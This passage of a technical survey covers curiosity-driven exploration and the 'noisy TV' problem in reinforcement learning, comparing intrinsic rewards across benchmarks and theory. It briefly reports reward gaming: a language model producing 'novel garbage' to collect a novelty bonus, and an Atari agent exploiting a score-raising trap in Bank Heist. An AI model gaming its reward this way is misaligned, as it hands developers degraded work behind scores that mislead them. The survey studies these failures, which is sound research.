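Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each Atari game they tested and ran it with and without noise. In the noisy versions, these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best result in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, a reward based on a learned distance between states, had the highest score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell by 100% with noise.

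The agents also received the game score, which gave them a reason to stop looking at photographs. These games therefore test the combined rewards, while the maze tests curiosity alone. Hou and colleagues report results from 128 random seeds, but their settings list 64 parallel copies of each game. If the seeds include parallel copies that trained one shared policy, far fewer than 128 runs were independent.

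### Why variance subtraction did so badly

AMA finished last in MountainCar, although it had resisted noise better than its rivals in its inventors' tests. Even without noise, it covered only 33.0% of the state space. With no noise to subtract, AMA should behave much like an agent rewarded for prediction error, which covered 91.8% in Mazzaglia and colleagues' version of the task. The two versions may differ in training length and other details, but a gap this large suggests that AMA had a problem unrelated to the added noise. Overestimating the variance would have this effect, because it cancels the reward for things the agent could still learn.

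Poor tuning could explain why AMA failed as it did in Hou and colleagues' experiments. AMA's performance depends on how much variance it subtracts and how its variance head trains. Mavor-Parker and colleagues searched for settings that worked, and with some of the other settings they tried, their agent hardly explored once the television was present. Hou and colleagues list the settings of their own method in detail but describe no separate search for the rival methods.

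The learning algorithm may also matter. Hou and colleagues used PPO in the Atari games but A2C in the maze. A2C lacks PPO's limit on policy changes, so it may give AMA less protection from occasional bad rewards.

Clipping could do the most harm in small tasks such as MountainCar, because a clipped AMA agent can ignore a screen of static and still be drawn to a single noisy number. Suppose that the noise is one number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, that the variance head has learned the correct variance, and that the agent replaces negative rewards with zero. The agent's reward for visiting the noise then averages 38% of the noise variance, however long it trains. If 10,000 independent pixels contain the same kind of noise, errors above and below the variance nearly cancel within each image, and the average reward is only about 0.4% of the variance.

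The type of noise can't explain everything. In the maze and the Atari games, an action triggered the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used photographs from the same collection, also triggered by an action, and they present AMA as a remedy for exactly this case.

Hou and colleagues' result is strong evidence that AMA is hard to use off the shelf, but only weak evidence against subtracting the noise. The best reward in the grid experiment also subtracted a noise estimate, and it did better than every reward that didn't. The two methods learn the estimate differently, and no study has compared them directly.

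### What rival studies agree on

The people who compare these methods have usually invented one of them. They have a reason to tune their own method carefully but less reason to favour one rival over another, so their comparisons between rivals deserve more trust.

| Study | Learning progress | Ensemble | RND | Beliefs about the rules | Noise subtraction | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
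| Bhaskara and Wang | One-step | No | Yes | No | Curiosity-Critic | Curiosity-Critic |
| Hou and colleagues | LPM | Yes | Yes | No | AMA | LPM |
| Joseph and colleagues | No | Plan2Explore and CIG | Yes | No | No | CIG |

By this standard, the best-supported finding is that ensembles handle noise better than RND when RND receives the noisy observations. With noise, the ensemble covered more than twice as much of MountainCar as RND did. Plan2Explore, whose curiosity reward is ensemble disagreement alone, kept solving Joseph and colleagues' noisy MiniGrid tasks, while RND's successes fell to almost zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found that the ensemble did better than RND in their own MiniGrid rooms. Joseph and colleagues are not quite neutral, because CIG uses the same ensemble as Plan2Explore, but the other two studies were promoting methods that compete with both ensembles and RND.

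The studies disagree on how much noise hurts an ensemble. Hou and colleagues' ensemble lost a third of its coverage in MountainCar, while Plan2Explore still solved all three noisy MiniGrid tasks in Joseph and colleagues' study. One possible reason is the difference in training. Joseph and colleagues trained all five networks on the same data and varied only their starting weights. In Pathak and colleagues' original design, each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so random outcomes add to the models' disagreement. If Hou and colleagues followed that design, part of the lost coverage may come from the sampling rather than from the use of an ensemble.

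One of Joseph and colleagues' tasks is an exception to the pattern. A robot arm presses buttons in a 3 × 3 puzzle, where each press switches the button and its neighbours on or off. In the noisy version, pressing the centre button also changed the robot to a random colour. RND, CIG and Plan2Explore all kept most of their coverage. Multiplying Plan2Explore's disagreement by E3B, a reward for novelty within an episode, gave the best result. It covered more of the puzzle with noise than without, and Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this.

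The trigger may explain why the noise did so little damage. In most noisy benchmarks, the noise is triggered by an action that is otherwise useless, such as "done", "drop" or standing still, so an agent that keeps repeating it stops exploring. Here, pressing the centre button triggers the noise but also changes the puzzle, so an agent attracted to the noise still interacts with the puzzle. A benchmark with a useful trigger may therefore hide the noise trap, which is at its worst when the trigger is useless.

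### What the extra robustness costs

Hou and colleagues say that LPM and AMA need similar amounts of computation, and that ensembles need much more because they contain several models. They infer this from the number of networks and report no running times. The argument is weak for designs like Plan2Explore's.

The critic in the grid adds even less overhead. From the layer sizes that Bhaskara and Wang list, the world model has about 267,000 parameters and the critic about 7,900, or 3% as many. The method also runs the updated world model once more on each observation to produce the critic's target. Five copies of the world model would have about 1.3 million parameters. Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out because they wanted to compare rewards available to a single model. That is a fair way to isolate the reward, but it leaves open whether an ensemble would have beaten the critic by enough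 to justify the extra computation.

The choice between one world model and five also depends on whether computation or environment steps are more limited. In a simulation that takes little computation to run, an agent with one model could use the computation it saves to train for longer. On a real robot, each step takes time and wears out parts, so five models may be worth the extra computation if they save steps. None of the three studies reports exploration per unit of computation, so we can't tell from their data which choice is better in either case.

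### What a fair test would need

Neither the grid nor Hou and colleagues' tests appear to have been independently replicated, and the field has no standard noisy benchmark. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), for example, introduced another noisy grid, with 256 × 256 cells, and compared the state coverage of its own method, C-TeC, only with the maximum possible. C-TeC visited every state, but without results from other methods in the same grid, nobody can tell whether the noise was a serious obstacle.

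The complaint about missing common tests extends beyond noise. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) faults four earlier surveys of intrinsic rewards for a "lack of empirical testing in a common framework". Keller and colleagues have since built such a framework, with 24 rewards inside one learning system. Training a reward never changes the world model directly, so each reward can affect the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect. They judge the model by how well it supports new tasks. Their tasks have no injected noise, but adding some would be an obvious next step.

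A shared framework would not remove the tuning problem. Joseph and colleagues used one world model for all seven rewards and gave the rival methods the default settings from their original publications. This is even-handed, but the defaults came from other learning systems and mostly from tasks without a noisy TV. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of tuning attempts on one set of noisy environments and then test it on another. The tuning should include the scale of the reward, which Hou and colleagues did not account for when they used a shared weight in their maze.

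Tests should also include several kinds of noise, because a method that handles one kind may fail on another. RND copes easily with a television that has eight channels but struggles with static. A single noisy number could trap a clipped AMA that ignores a noisy screen. Testing a critic requires noise whose strength differs between places, and testing an ensemble requires noise in the input as well as in the outcome.

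More runs would help too. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 44 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points. Five runs are enough to establish the critic's lead in the grid, where the runs were very consistent, but not to show which method is better in MountainCar, where the scores were close.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Joseph and colleagues' hardest noisy MiniGrid task, APT, which rewards reaching states far from those already visited, spread its visits more evenly over the grid than any other method but almost never solved the task. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the visit-count agent spent more late steps in the learnable half than RND on position did, but learned much less about it. Coverage and time spent near useful things are only substitutes for learning, so a fair test should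 also measure how much the world model has learned.

A benchmark should also distinguish a bad reward from one that is hard to train on. Either could explain AMA's poor score. In a planning study of 22 small classes of environments, Viteri and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by computing the best policy for each reward exactly and examining the evidence it collects. Such calculations are impossible for Atari, but a benchmark could include a few environments small enough for them. The oracle in the grid serves a similar purpose, because it shows how well the agent would do with a perfect noise estimate. Every noisy benchmark could include such an oracle and a random walk to show readers both ends of the scale.

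The largest gap in the comparison is the absence of Bayesian information gain methods. Hou and colleagues say that these methods need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images, and Elmoznino and colleagues agree that the exact calculation is generally intractable. This is a good reason to leave them out of tests in a 3D maze, but not in MountainCar, where the state is two numbers. VIME and latent Bayesian surprise had already reached between 69% and 87% coverage on a noisy version of MountainCar. Those figures are higher than LPM's 67.0%, but they come from a study with different noise and training, and no one has yet compared the three methods in the same setup.

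## Whether the remedies help where no noise is injected

In most of the tests so far, researchers added the noise themselves. A remedy may not help an agent that never encounters such noise, and it may require more computation or slow the agent's learning.

On one view, the noisy TV is an artificial test, and plain prediction error is good enough as long as the agent predicts a good representation of its observations instead of raw pixels. Strong results on standard benchmarks support this view. On the opposing view, those benchmarks contain unusually little noise, so good results on them can miss a problem that would appear in real environments. Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* gives the example of a curious warehouse robot that wastes its time watching another robot whose goal it doesn't understand.

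### Twenty-four rewards in one system

In the broadest comparison without added noise, from November 2026, Keller and colleagues put 24 intrinsic rewards into DreamerV3, a learning system that trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model. Nine of the rewards belong to what they call the curiosity family, which includes prediction error, ensembles, RND and learning progress. Four "entropy" rewards favour rarely visited states, and eleven "competency" rewards favour behaviour with distinguishable effects. They ran each reward with three kinds of world model, which either reconstruct the observation, predict an encoding of the next observation, or match an encoding of the current one.

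The experiment that produced the mean gains had three stages:

1. The agent explored on intrinsic reward alone, for 1 million steps as a simulated two-legged walker or 5 million steps in Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and crafting tools.
2. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience, but reset the networks that choose actions for a task and predict its reward.
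3. The agent practised a task with extrinsic reward, for 200,000 steps of running with the walker or 500,000 steps of Craftax.

They measured the benefit of the first stage as

gain = 100 × (return after exploring and practising − return after the same practice from scratch) / reference return

where the reference return is the score of an agent trained on the task reward. A gain of 20% therefore means that exploration added a fifth of the reference return. It doesn't mean that the agent scored 20% more than the one that started from scratch. The averages below cover nine settings: the walker with joint sensors, the walker with a camera, and Craftax, each with the three world models.

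| Reward | Mean gain |
|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 12.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% |
| Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX) | 18.0% |
| Conditional Information Gain (CIG) | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% |
| RND with episodic memory | 23.8% |
| APT (distance from earlier states) | −1.7% |
| Proto-RL (distance from earlier states, in features learned for the purpose) | 25.8% |

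Raw prediction error scores only 2.1 points below disagreement and 2.4 points below RND. On the walker's running task, where the reference return is about 553, a 2.1-point gap is a difference in return of about 12. Raw error scores 7 points above CIG, which had the best overall result in its inventors' noisy tests. Keller and colleagues conclude that a strong world model can provide much of what a more elaborate reward is meant to add.

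The small differences deserve little weight because the nine settings cover only two tasks, running and Craftax, and the rewards also differ in their features, estimators and settings. The baseline agent has no earlier experience, so part of each gain may come from having any experience, however it was collected.

The comparison also leaves out much of this debate. Keller and colleagues included a learning-progress reward, γ-Progress, but don't discuss its mean gain. They tested neither noise subtraction nor a Bayesian neural network like VIME's. Because the tasks had no added noise, the results suggest that disagreement and RND lower performance little or not at all when noise is scarce, but the results can't show that prediction error is safe to use when noise is plentiful.

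The world model that reconstructs observations worked best overall, but it may be a bad choice for noisy environments. To reconstruct a screen of static, a model has to store the static in its features. An agent that predicts those features would face much the same noise as one that predicts pixels.

#### Adding an episodic memory to RND

The best curiosity reward in the table is Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies two kinds of novelty:

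reward = novelty within the episode × novelty over the agent's lifetime

The first factor compares the current state with recent ones, using inverse-dynamics features. The second is the capped RND error. A familiar room can therefore yield reward again in a new episode, but the agent gets little for staying in it.

In Craftax, NGU with the reconstructing world model scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match NGU. But NGU had already explored for 5 million steps before practice began. Exploring first is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can reuse that exploration for several tasks, or if practice on the task takes far more resources than free exploration.

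Keller and colleagues suggest that NGU's memory helps with Craftax's chains of achievements, such as gathering materials before crafting a tool. However, their version trains its policy on imagined 15-step sequences, and its episodic memory covers only the current one. A memory this short can discourage the agent from going in circles, but it can hardly cover a long crafting project.

#### How the yardstick affects the ranking

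Keller and colleagues call curiosity the strongest family. On a scale where 100 means first place in every setting and 0 means last, the top four curiosity rewards average 83, the entropy rewards 65 and the top four competency rewards 53. Averaging only the top four favours curiosity over entropy, because it leaves out the five weakest of the nine curiosity rewards but includes all four entropy rewards. Proto-RL, which has the highest mean gain in the table, is an entropy reward.

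A different reward comes out best when the measure is similarity to real flies. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic rewards and compared its behaviour and internal activity with recordings from real flies. DIAYN, a competency reward for learning skills that an observer can tell apart, gave the closest match.

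### Prediction error in a learned representation

The case for plain prediction error had already become much stronger in 2022. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, in *BYOL-Explore*, trained an encoder, a world model and an exploring policy with a single prediction error. The world model summarises the agent's history and predicts how the encoder will represent future observations. The error is

‖prediction / length of prediction − target / length of target‖²

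The target comes from a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Training lowers the error, while the policy seeks situations where the error is high. The algorithm rescales the error before using it as a reward, and usually sets below-average values to zero so that the agent concentrates on the largest errors first.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on eight first-person 3D tasks with rare rewards. In one, the agent has to find a bat, knock down a ball, place the ball on a sensor and enter a chamber to collect an apple. A single agent learned all eight tasks together from a mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic reward. It did well on five and beat the human score on four, whereas significant progress had previously required human demonstrations. Agents using RND or prediction error in inverse-dynamics features earned nothing on most of the tasks.

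In Atari, a larger version of BYOL-Explore beat the human score in all ten of the hardest exploration games. With no extrinsic reward, the agent found more than 20 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* on average, compared with 17 in the best published RND result. Performance fell sharply in both Atari and the 3D tasks when Guo and colleagues replaced the learned target with a fixed random one, which supports the claim that the representation matters a great deal.

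Guo and colleagues also tested BYOL-Explore with noise in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They doubled the width of the screen and filled the added half with random blocks, which changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing. RND got stuck doing nothing and made no progress. BYOL-Explore still made progress, although they had given it a larger prediction network for this test. Their explanation is that BYOL-Explore's encoder can lower its error by dropping details that don't help to predict the future, which RND's random target can't do.

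This protection was unreliable. Similar noise trapped BYOL-Explore in the maze used by Jarrett and colleagues, possibly because it covered the agent's view, whereas the Atari noise occupied a separate half of the screen and was easier to separate from the game.

#### What sticky actions revealed

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, BYOL-Explore, suits fairly deterministic environments and is not designed to fully handle randomness such as sticky actions, which their Atari tests didn't use. In Jarrett and colleagues' sticky version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, BYOL-Explore failed on intrinsic reward alone, and adding the game score helped only marginally. A small, common change to a standard protocol was enough to stop an agent that had looked excellent without it, which is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem.

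*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* argues that sticky actions can't trap an agent, because their randomness doesn't depend on its policy. But an agent can choose to stay where that randomness affects what it sees next, and Burda and colleagues' prediction-error agent got stuck at the boundary between two rooms. If the game repeats the previous action 10% of the time and this decides which room comes next, each attempt to cross has an average of 0.47 bits of surprisal that learning can't remove.

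### Bank Heist

An unmodified game can contain a trap too. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. The car can leave a maze through the side of the screen, and each time it enters or leaves, the banks move to random positions. The player can also drop dynamite, which is hard for an agent to predict.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the trap in videos of an agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features. With no extrinsic reward, this agent learned to drive in and out of the maze forever while dropping dynamite. The moving banks are a natural case of action-triggered noise, because the agent decides when to cross the edge of the screen and nobody had added a television or a special action.

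The trap also raised the agent's score, because a bank occasionally reappeared on top of the car, which earned points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured coverage as the number of maze pixels the car crossed per episode, and found that it fell sharply as the score rose. When they subtracted the predicted noise from the same reward, the agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly. The scores alone would have made the trapped agent look like the better explorer.

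The published version of the study, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, reports only coverage and makes the trap look less universal. Most of the other methods were relatively unaffected by it, though they didn't explore especially well. A noise-subtracting agent that predicted pixels learned that the police leave the car alone if it robs no banks, so it could drive around undisturbed. Two of its five runs had good coverage, two had extremely good coverage, and in one the agent stopped exploring. Coverage per episode is an imperfect measure, because these undisturbed episodes were very long and gave the car more time to cross new pixels.

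Jarrett and colleagues later used the same game, but their curious agent, BYOL-Explore, fell into the trap and scored badly, whereas the earlier trapped agent had scored highly. Their hindsight version of BYOL-Explore scored far better. They used the score as a stand-in for exploration, so their result doesn't show how much of the maze either agent covered.

Game scores are therefore weak evidence about exploration unless something else confirms that the two are correlated. Mavor-Parker and colleagues believe this holds in *Space Invaders* and *Super Mario Bros.*, where points or distance largely reflect progress through the game. Burda and colleagues found that curious agents outscored random play in most Atari games, but this result needs similar confirmation before it can count as evidence of broad exploration. Keller and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training the agent on the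 task after it explores, so the score measures how useful the exploration was.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently begun using curiosity rewards to train language models. In a common method, a model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model can learn only from solutions it writes, so researchers add bonuses to make it try more varied ones.

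*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that it considered unlikely:

bonus = −average log-probability of the words in the answer

This bonus is also surprisal, but it measures the surprisal of the model's own words instead of the environment's response. Adding the bonus directly to the ordinary reward can make training unstable, so *CDE* limits it to a fixed fraction of that reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards improbable reasoning steps, with a penalty that stops a few very unlikely words from dominating.

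The program that checks the answers is usually deterministic, so the noise here comes from the way the model picks its words. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability between two words that mean the same thing. Like a toss of the coin in room B, each choice has 1 bit of surprisal however often the model makes it, and it teaches the model nothing about mathematics.

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (October 2026), Punjwani and Goldblum used RND instead, applying it to the language model's internal activity averaged over each solution. The model received this bonus only for correct answers. When it also received the bonus for wrong ones, it could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage", and training became unstable.

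Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly to the reward slightly hurt results. Punjwani and Goldblum did better by separating exploration from the final model. They trained one model, the explorer, with the bonus and discarded any answers that were wrong, incomplete or stuck in repetition loops. They then trained a second model, the student, on the shortest remaining answer to each problem, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning without the bonus. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks with one attempt per problem. DAPO is the standard training algorithm they started from.

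| Model | DAPO | DAPO with RND bonus | Student, one round | Student, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 34.8% |

The direct bonus also lowered performance on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following below that of the original model. The maths reward doesn't measure those abilities, so nothing in training corrected the decline.

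It is less clear how much of the student's gain comes from novelty. Two other novelty bonuses also beat DAPO, but the published tables don't include the same procedure with the bonus switched off, so filtering and retraining may account for part of the gain. With a very strong bonus, the smallest model's explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per problem in a maths competition, compared with 8.9 for the original model. Each problem has only one correct answer, so almost all the extra answers were wrong.

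Punjwani and Goldblum didn't test the bonus with injected noise. An obvious test would be to let the model call a tool that returns random text and see whether it learns to call the tool before giving a correct answer.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling such methods curiosity at all. Their November paper, which has Schmidhuber as a co-author, is an argument without experiments. They set four requirements for a curious agent:

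- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions during the current interaction.
- It chooses actions that it expects to improve them further.
- It retains the improvement after the original observations have left its context window, the limited stretch of text that a language model can process at once.

An agent that isn't given a question must also choose what to investigate. Amayuelas and colleagues say that *CDE* and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* fail the first requirement because both measure the model's own output. By the same standard, Punjwani and Goldblum's bonus fails too, since it rewards variety in what the model writes and doesn't involve predicting the environment.

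One reply is that a language model already learns from its context, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate there. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements. But the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn more, and it loses the improvement once the observations leave the context.

Amayuelas and colleagues give WorldLLM as an example of a system that meets all four requirements. It keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations, and chooses actions by intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as that reward. Learning progress did worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating it.

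## Limits of the distinction between learnable and random

Many of the failures described so far come from poor estimates, such as measuring progress on the sample just trained on, or learning a noise floor before the world model has stabilized. Better estimation would fix those failures, but what counts as learnable would still depend on the learner.

### Noise to one model, a pattern to another

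Suppose a pseudorandom generator replaces the coin in room B. This program stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An agent with unlimited computing time could try every seed, find the one that fits the readings so far, and predict the rest. If the seed has 256 bits, an ideal Bayesian agent that knows the program gains at most 256 bits of information from the display and then leaves.

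A real agent sees endless static. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the difference exact. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to data X within a time limit, they pick the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn. The second measures what still looks random to that observer. They prove that the output of a secure generator falls almost entirely into the second term for any observer limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If a 256-bit seed produces a million readings, such an observer sees roughly a million bits of apparent noise and almost no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most of cryptography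 does.

Better estimation can't solve this problem. If an agent could quickly compute a bounded reward that averaged noticeably higher on the pseudorandom display than on true coin flips, that reward would be a fast test for telling the two apart, and by definition no such test exists for a secure generator.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) already ties interest to a "computationally limited, subjective observer" who is learning to compress the data better. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes an awkward consequence, which it credits to Steve Rayhawk. An agent stores 2n bits from a pseudorandom generator without knowing the n-bit seed, then looks the seed up. It can now replace the whole sequence with the seed and a short program. With n = 1,000, storage falls from 2,000 bits to about 1,000. The agent earns about 1,000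 bits of compression progress, and more with a larger n, for something most people would find very boring.

How much reward the trick yields depends on how computing time is penalized. If time isn't penalized, looking up the seed gains nothing, because a short program could already search all the seeds for the one that fits the start of the sequence. If the penalty is logarithmic, the gain is about log n, or 10 bits here. But Schmidhuber designed compression progress for agents that can't search 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, and as Looks points out, the trick works on these agents.

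Many generators are weaker than this, and neural networks can learn some of them. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on a family of generators that keep a hidden number s, update it by

s ← (a × s + c) mod m

and output a scrambled selection of its bits. After reading enough outputs, the network could predict the next ones, even for values of a and c that it had not seen in training. It needed about √m/2 outputs to reach 90% accuracy, or 128 when m is 2¹⁶. Larger networks needed half as many outputs as smaller ones for the same accuracy. Without the scrambling, *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) had reported success up to m = 2³².

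NumPy's default generator belongs to the scrambled family and has m = 2¹²⁸. If the √m/2 rule held for this generator, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ of its outputs, so for practical purposes its output is noise.

At m = 2²⁰, a network trained from random weights was still stuck at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps, though this was above the 0.1% expected from guessing. A network that started from weights trained on m = 2¹⁸ did not stall and ended with a much higher accuracy. During the stall, a progress reward would have been close to zero, and a critic trained on the errors would have settled on a high estimate of the noise floor.

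Bhaskara and Wang defend such a floor by arguing that an agent gains nothing from data its current model can't learn. This is true of a secure generator and nearly true of NumPy's, but not of the generator with m = 2²⁰, whose sequence the same network could learn after practising on an easier one. So a flat learning curve shows at most that the display isn't worth watching yet.

The agent then needs a reason to come back. As with other late starts, random visits can help only if the agent keeps checking all its noisy places. Prediction error, despite its faults, would keep the agent in front of the display until its model was ready to learn from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat identifying in advance which data will allow later progress as a separate bottleneck.

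### What predictions alone can't reveal

Elmoznino and colleagues study a learner that has no such limits and whose predictions are already ideal. They train a sequence model on many episodes and then freeze its weights, so that it learns only in context, from the observations in its input. The facts θ that govern the environment stay fixed during an episode and vary between episodes. In their theory, the model's predictions are exactly Bayesian. A designer can build a reward from these predictions, and can hide an observation from the model to see how they change, but cannot directly access the model's beliefs about θ.

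They prove in Theorem 1 that no single reward built from finitely many predictions has an average equal to information gain in all environments whose randomness carries over from one step to the next. The proof uses a display that shows 0 or 1 and switches with an unknown probability θ at each step. The model's predictions for a sequence of n steps depend only on the averages of θ, θ², ..., θⁿ. Information gain also depends on the average entropy of a switch, which no finite list of those averages determines.

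Take a reward that uses only three successive readings, which gives the display two chances to switch.

| Belief about θ | Average θ | Average θ² | Average entropy of a switch | Information gain from the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.675 bits | 0.047 bits |
| 0.15 (80%) or 0.4 (20%) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.682 bits | 0.040 bits |

Both beliefs give identical predictions for the three readings, so any reward computed from those predictions is also identical, even though the information gain differs. A fourth reading would distinguish these two beliefs, but however many readings there are, some other pair of beliefs gives identical predictions for all of them.

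The bias in this example is small, and it shrinks as the reward uses more predictions, because sums of powers of θ can approximate the entropy arbitrarily closely. So Theorem 1 rules out an exact match, but its proof doesn't show that a practical reward must be far off. The theorem also applies only to the predictions of a single model. An ensemble, or a network with explicit beliefs about its weights, gives the designer more information, though those beliefs are only approximate.

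The bias can be much larger for the reward that Elmoznino and colleagues propose. It measures how much an observation helps to predict everything that comes after it:

reward = log p(later observations | all earlier ones) − log p(later observations | the same, with this one hidden)

By their Theorem 3, its average is

information gain + abductive term − residual

The residual is the information about θ that the observation would still add if the agent already knew all the later observations. The abductive term is the information the current state gives about the next state to an agent that already knows the rules. As the episode gets longer, the residual vanishes but the abductive term does not.

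This makes the reward vulnerable to noise that persists between readings. If the coin in room B flips afresh at every step and the agent knows its odds, one reading gives no information about the next, and the abductive term is zero. The earlier display, however, holds its number until the agent presses a button. If the agent presses and then waits, it can predict the next reading perfectly from the random number it has just seen. The abductive term is then 1 bit, although the agent has learned nothing about the rules. The agent can collect this bit indefinitely by alternating between pressing and waiting, so this reward also has the remote control problem.

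Leaving a gap before the observations to be predicted weakens the abductive term, provided the environment's current state eventually stops affecting later ones. However, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that rewards of this general form can match information gain everywhere only if the gap grows without limit. Sequence models predict poorly across long gaps because they have to average over all the states in between.

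#### Experiments that don't depend on the current state

The abductive term disappears if each outcome depends on the action and on θ but not on the current state, as in many scientific experiments and much of active learning. The average reward then never exceeds the information gain, and approaches it as more observations follow.

Learning progress on the observation just seen, measured here in log probability, errs in the other direction, because on average it equals or exceeds the information gain. An in-context learner can compute it from predictions alone only in this setting, where the designer can have the model predict a repeat of the same experiment.

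For the first flip of a coin with unknown odds, the information gain is 0.279 bits and learning progress averages 0.415 bits. The reward for helping later predictions averages 0.082 bits if one flip follows, 0.218 bits if nine follow and 0.272 bits if ninety-nine follow.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested both rewards on three tasks of this kind:

- choosing where to measure an unknown function, with measurement noise arranged in a checkerboard
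- guessing a secret code in the game Mastermind, where one colour could produce random feedback
- discovering the rules of Alchemy, a game of stones and potions, where one stone could produce random results

With noise, policies trained on surprisal did worse than random choices in all three tasks, although surprisal was nearly optimal in Mastermind without noise. The other two rewards still performed well with noise, and in the function task they did as well as training directly on the final test score. None of these tasks has an abductive term, so the experiments don't show how much such a term would hurt an agent in a maze or a video game. The experiments also used models trained on randomly chosen actions, which may predict poorly on the unusual data that a curious policy collects.

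### An alarm that may never ring

An agent can explore badly even when it computes its reward exactly and finds the best possible policy. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a digit and a colour after each button press, chosen by a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

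Inspecting is the better exploration in the sense that an inspector could produce a history with the same statistics as a player's, but a player couldn't produce an inspector's. The inspector would simulate the display from the known rule and combine the result with its own observations. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or never, so in the worst case the player's guess at the inspection result is no better than a coin flip.

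| Reward | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus, over 64 steps or more | Play | The display keeps producing a variety of readings |
| Surprisal, or the Square agent's reward, with any discount | Play | Known randomness stays unpredictable |
| Empowerment (how much actions influence a later observation), with any discount | Play | The buttons influence the digit |
| Information gain, with any discount | Inspect | The same information arrives sooner |
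| Information gain, undiscounted total | No preference | Both choices yield 2 bits |

The information-gain results are for an agent that initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first reading, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. The entropy of these beliefs is 2 bits. The next table gives the average number of bits the agent has gained after different numbers of alarm readings.

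| Alarm readings | Inspecting | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 1.993 |

The inspector is always ahead, so any discounting favours inspecting. Without discounting, the totals are equal because the player's lag shrinks to zero. After ten silent readings, the player assigns a probability of about 0.1% to a later ring.

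How much the tie matters depends on how far one trusts the player's initial beliefs. Judged by those beliefs, a player loses almost nothing in the long run. But no player can give a guarantee that holds in every possible world, even if its alarm is allowed to come arbitrarily late.

The tie can't arise if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them a positive probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain then rises with every strict improvement in exploration. If some policy can reproduce the evidence of all the others, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that can do so. The proof relies on the probability a of the least likely world, because an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any single world. The proof doesn't cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays and therefore no least likely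 world. If the alarm had to ring within ten readings or not at all, ten readings would settle the question and playing would lose nothing.

The result also depends on how the agent measures a change of belief. Suppose it can learn either four fair bits at once or three of them one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses to learn less. Discounting can have a similar effect, because an agent may choose a little information now over more later.

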